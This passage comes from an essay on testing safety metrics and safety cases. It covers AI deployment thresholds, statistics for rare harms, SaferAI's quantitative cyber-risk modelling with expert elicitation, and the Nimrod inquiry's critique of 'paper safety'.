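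The sketch usefully limits when its argument applies. It allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for additional training with up to a tenth of the original compute. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The weakest part of the sketch is the connection between the tests and the objective. If a model fails a virology test, that is a reason to think it can't help much with a weapon, but neither the test nor the experts' judgement can distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch is only an illustration and may not be sound. They also say a developer must justify its thresholds by explaining why a system below them is safe enough to release.

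A more recent template, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), similarly requires the developer to break down the system's safety into metrics with thresholds, defend each threshold, and state in advance how it will combine the results. Stating this in advance prevents the developer from choosing whichever weighting makes the model pass.

Developers don't always supply this argument for the thresholds they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that would deploy a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below 1 in 2. The quoted policy gives no reason for setting the first limit at 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 200. To justify that limit, the developer would have to estimate how many people ask such questions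 with bad intentions, how often they would succeed by rephrasing a refused question, and how much an answer would help them. The honesty limit is even harder to defend, because a model that was dishonest in 49% of the tests would pass.

The policy is also vague about what happens after a breach. It says that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. That could be a reasonable judgement, for instance if a model helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. But if the developer can make this judgement after seeing the score, the threshold doesn't commit it to anything.

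### How weak can the link be?

Many measures of engineering quality are only indirectly connected to harm, but sometimes there is nothing better. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, propose conformity with industry safety standards as one basis for predicting that a car will be safe, because early fleets drive too few miles to give a reliable death rate. The link is plausible because the standards require engineers to look for hazards and deal with them. But in a companion post to *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, Koopman warns that companies often claim conformity when they have applied the standard only to the hardware, even though much of the car's safety depends on software.

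Each additional step between a metric and an outcome weakens the correlation between them. Suppose four steps lead from code quality to crashes, each variable in the chain depends only on the one before, and neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.7. In the simplest (jointly normal) case, the correlation between code quality and crashes is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If each correlation is 0.5, the result is about 0.06. If a company used a metric that weak to pick the safest tenth of its software teams, those teams would be only about 0.11 standard deviations safer than average, compared with 1.40 for a metric with a correlation of 0.8.

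An indirect metric can still be a good reason to stop. For example, a large gap in test coverage is a good reason even if nobody can say how many crashes the untested code would cause. A safety case should include such metrics as minimum requirements, but improvements above the minimum should count for little.

People who use a metric should be able to name the harm it is meant to predict, describe a believable route from what it measures to that harm, and give a reading that would make them delay or stop the work. They should also be able to say what evidence would persuade them to abandon the metric. If they can't, but the number helps them run the project, they should label it as housekeeping and keep it out of bonuses and safety reports. The share of meeting notes that staff file on time probably belongs in this group. If a number doesn't help them run the project either, they should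 stop collecting it.

The safety centre of IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, says that leading metrics are "not predictive of the future". This is true of a metric by itself. For example, if cars follow too closely for 3% of their miles, predicting crashes also requires knowing how often traffic brakes hard and how often the cars fail to stop. But if leading metrics couldn't help predict harm even as part of such an argument, companies would have little reason to collect them for safety.

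A company can also strengthen an indirect link by collecting evidence about one of its steps. For example, whenever software fails on the road, engineers can record whether the tests had run the faulty code. Suppose the tests missed 10% of the code. If 40 of the next 50 faults are in that 10%, the company can use coverage to find where its problems are. If only five are, the untested code is no worse than the rest, and the company should look for a better metric.

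## How can the argument be tested when the harm is rare?

When the harm is rare, there are too few cases to test the whole argument directly. But people can test parts of it by checking single steps, using records from other sites, writing down forecasts before the results arrive, and watching for events that shouldn't happen if the argument is right. Any of these tests can expose a bad argument, though passing them doesn't prove an argument right.

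Suppose a company has 50 plants, with an average 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster at each plant every year. Suppose also that the half with worse readings on some metric are three times as dangerous as the others, so that three-quarters of disasters will happen at those plants. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that pattern from coincidence, the company needs about 30 disasters, which would take about 600 years. It has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of having no disasters in its first ten years.

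Thorsen and Njå (2014) add in *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* that the causes of major accidents are often fragmented and hard to measure, and that experts dispute theories of how accidents happen. That makes it harder to know which steps to test. Some harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, have no recorded cases.

### Testing one step

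A step that ends in a fairly common event is the easiest to test. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011) used a survey of 2,188 people at an oil and gas company to measure *safety climate*, roughly how seriously workers think the company takes safety. Across 28 offshore installations, those with worse scores had more oil or gas leaks over the next 12 months.

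Payne and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* that most studies of safety climate compare survey scores with injuries that had already happened. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may think less of their managers, so a low score could be a result of the injury rather than a warning of it. Studies that measured climate first are better evidence, and they also support a link with later injuries.

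The offshore result supports the step from safety climate to leaks, but not the step from leaks to explosions. Poor climate might be associated with small drips from worn seals, while the large leaks that cause explosions might come from design errors. Also, with only 28 installations, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could easily miss a weaker one.

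The steps also have to hold at the same sites. Suppose operators' mistakes cause most leaks at old plants but few at new ones, and training reduces mistakes only at new plants. Averaged over all plants, training reduces mistakes and mistakes cause leaks, so both steps pass even though training prevents hardly any leaks.

### Records from other sites

A company with too few accidents to test a metric can check whether it predicted accidents elsewhere, though for a long time few people did. Salas and Hallowell (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators*, wrote that researchers had developed many leading indicators for construction but had not validated their ability to predict. They studied oil and gas projects. Earlier validation work by Hallowell and his colleagues used the recordable injury rate as the outcome, so it is evidence about injuries more than deaths.

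Findings in construction vary. *Leading indicators of oil and gas construction safety* reports "substantial to strong" correlations between contractors' safety results and factors such as how they managed the risks of work in progress. But in *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, a doctoral dissertation that Hallowell supervised, Alruqi describes the relationships between leading and lagging indicators as inconsistent.

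Small samples probably explain some of the inconsistency. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) compared 47 projects using zero-inflated Poisson models, which suit data with more zeros than chance would produce. Construction records often have many zeros because some projects are short and some crews don't report injuries. The study concluded that research covering many employers is more likely to have enough data to show an association. If 100 companies like the one with 50 plants combined their records, they could collect 30 disasters in six years instead of 600 years. But they would be combining different kinds of plant, which can create a correlation that holds at none of them, as could happen with sand pits and underground mines.

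Managers' reactions also complicate the test. In the five-year infrastructure study by Lingard and colleagues (2017), safety activity and injury rates each predicted the other, so researchers need to test the relationship in both directions.

Metrics can also fail this test. The Workwell audit scored how well firms in Ontario managed safety. The items within each part of the audit agreed well with one another, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the audit worked, but researchers could not establish that the scores predicted firms' later compensation claims.

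Researchers should choose the metric using one group of sites and test it on another. If they try 20 useless metrics on the same data, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). A metric that also predicts harm at the second group of sites is less likely to be a fluke. But if nobody at those sites had a reason to manipulate the metric, it may still fail once the company ties bonuses to it.

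### Forecasts made in advance

Before deployment, the company can also write down what the argument predicts. It needs to specify which events count, over what period, who will count them and what result would be too high. The company that expected six crashes from its fleet and had 18 could tell that its argument was wrong because it had made a specific prediction. If it had forecast between zero and 50 crashes, 18 would have fallen within the range and the error would not have shown.

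Forecasts of very rare events are much less informative. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that at least one attack by a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available.

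Suppose forecasters expect the chance of an attack in a given year to rise from 5% to 15% if a certain ability becomes widely available, and it does. Someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the forecasters are right and that the ability makes no difference. A year without an attack would lower her confidence in them only from 50% to 47%, while an attack that year would raise it to 75%. If the ability doesn't become widely available, the year's outcome doesn't test the forecast.

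GovAI also reports that a forecast of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold under the same condition. This forecast is easier to check against actual events because damage happens every year, although a single attack could account for most of a year's total.

### Surprises and precursors

A safety argument can be tested while the system is running by looking for surprises and broken assumptions. A single night with only one controller working, as at Überlingen, can show that the argument no longer holds. A year of fully staffed nights supports the assumption about staffing, but it doesn't support assumptions that nobody wrote down.

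Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet new kinds of odd event by counting the kinds it has met exactly once, a standard method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fleet logs 1,000 odd events and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, about 4% of future odd events will be of kinds the fleet has never seen, assuming it keeps driving in the same conditions. If the figure is low, the engineers have seen most of what they are likely to meet, but the remaining kinds could still be harmful.

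More frequent events can also stand in for the harm if people know how often they lead to it, but that ratio is usually the weak point. Suppose an industry has recorded 6,000 leaks and three major fires, or one fire for every 2,000 leaks. With only three fires, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 700 to one in about 9,700. Even if a plant counts its leaks perfectly, its forecast of fires will be uncertain by a factor of 14.

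The ratio can also change when engineers try to reduce the number of leaks. If they halve it by fixing the smallest leaks, fires may be as frequent as before. Falling precursor counts are therefore good evidence of falling risk only if the mix of events stays roughly the same. Even a well-measured ratio may not apply to a new technology, as Waymo's crashes showed.

### Risk models for harms without a record

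If the harm has never happened, people can break the path to it into steps and ask experts to estimate how likely each one is. Nuclear engineers did this in WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor accidents. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the American regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. The accident supported the study's judgement about which events to examine, though a single accident couldn't confirm its probabilities.

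SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to do the same for cyberattacks that use AI. It set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). For each type of attack, the expected damage in a year is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the total would be $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the total would be about five times as large (1.5⁴). Errors multiply in the same way. If the estimate of each factor could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they all go in the same direction.

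The difficult part is getting from a test score to these factors. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They told experts that a cybercrime group had a 25% chance of developing and deploying malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had an AI model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. They worked in two groups, discussed each puzzle and revised their answers. The researchers dropped two experts who had misread the question. These are the final answers of the five experts who estimated every puzzle:

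| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The average for the hardest puzzle is 58%, 12 percentage points from the nearest expert's answer. The average also depends on how many people were in each group. With two in Group A and three in Group B, it would have been about 51%.

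The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles wouldn't settle this, and recommend measuring steps more directly, for instance by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

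SaferAI's larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated only one of the nine attack types, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because that alone required up to 50 estimates from each person.

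The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. An expert far from the group's average should arguably have been less sure, but this pattern was strong for some experts and almost absent for others (correlations from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI help as without it. Even if all nine experts had agreed, they could all have been far from the truth.

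For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model playing five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts could be compared with human ones, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'.

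The models estimated that the AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven scenarios and reduced it in two. SaferAI attributes the reductions partly to a flaw in the simulated estimates. The baseline allowed for a few very large losses, but the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

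A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be better to show experts the AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more on security. An expert can allow for these reactions, but a calculation that multiplies fixed factors leaves them out. The commenter also pointed out that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree with the way the organisers combined the answers.

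SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but conceded that the finding might not apply here. It also agreed that the fixed factors were probably the approach's biggest drawback for now. It hoped to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them.

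I think the most useful next step is to compare experts' direct estimates with the model's total. A direct estimate can include things the model omits, but nobody can check its parts separately. If the experts' estimates are ten times the model's total, someone has to explain the difference. Some factors can also be compared with counts of real events, such as ransomware attacks in a year, although victims and attackers both have reasons to hide them.

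The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what that is. After a workshop with 22 experts, they list validation among the open questions. They note that nuclear risk modelling assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance, which is harder for a system that people can use for almost anything.

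### When the argument is written to fit the conclusion

A linking argument can also be a rationalisation. Someone who has already decided that a system is safe or a metric is useful can usually find reasons to say so.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's report that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

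In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". He criticised safety cases that were too long and obscure, were written by outside contractors without enough help from the people who operated the equipment, and took safety for granted from the start. Auditors had checked only the process. Such a check could confirm that a hazard log existed, but not whether anyone had noticed a fuel pipe near a heat source.

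Leveson's broader criticism is that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite her work among studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues (2020), who are researchers in the field, also ask what evidence there is that safety cases work and how to get more.

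Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for safety activities that give people more confidence than the information justifies. For example, a review might approve 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. If a system has a 50% chance of being safe before the review, approval raises that to only 51%, however much time and paperwork the review takes.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod needed a better safety case. In a passage of the Nimrod Review quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he says that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the danger was present in the aircraft and engineers could have found it. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail crash, held a similar view. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*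 quotes him as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk".

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their authors would begin with what could go wrong. A new name may not change much by itself. Independent reviewers could do more if they are assigned to find faults, can delay the project, and don't depend on the people they criticise for their next contract. The authors should also say in advance what would refute each claim. For example, a company that says inspections prevent leaks could commit to withdrawing the claim if plants with complete inspections leak as often as the others over the next three years.

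A company can also test its reviewers by giving them a safety case with ten planted errors, such as a missing hazard or an unjustified threshold, and counting how many they find. If they find two, their approval of the real case means little. Finding nine would be more encouraging, though planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

### When to retire a metric

Metrics and risk models become outdated as the hazard changes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A metric based on how quickly companies restore encrypted files would capture less and less of the damage this group does. Murray and colleagues expect risk models to need constant updating and eventual replacement.

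There are several good reasons to retire a metric:

- It failed a test that was large enough to detect a useful relationship. A failure in a small sample is a reason to collect more data.
- The path to harm has changed, for example because the company has replaced the equipment that the metric monitors.
- It no longer distinguishes safer sites or systems from more dangerous ones. If it still catches the occasional serious lapse, the company can keep it as a minimum requirement.
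- People have learned to improve it without reducing harm, and removing it from bonuses hasn't restored its value.
- Nobody can name a reading that would change a decision.

A metric can be worth keeping even if it has never changed a decision. A smoke alarm may be silent for ten years, but everyone knows what they would do if it sounded. The metric to drop is one whose bad readings would lead only to more discussion.

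The people whose performance a metric measures shouldn't decide when to drop it, because they will be most tempted to do so when the readings are bad. A company can avoid this by deciding, when it adopts the metric, when to review it and what result would end its use. It shouldn't retire a metric while a breach is unresolved. When it introduces a replacement, it should collect both metrics for about a year, since otherwise a change in the figures could come from the new definition rather than from a change at the plant.
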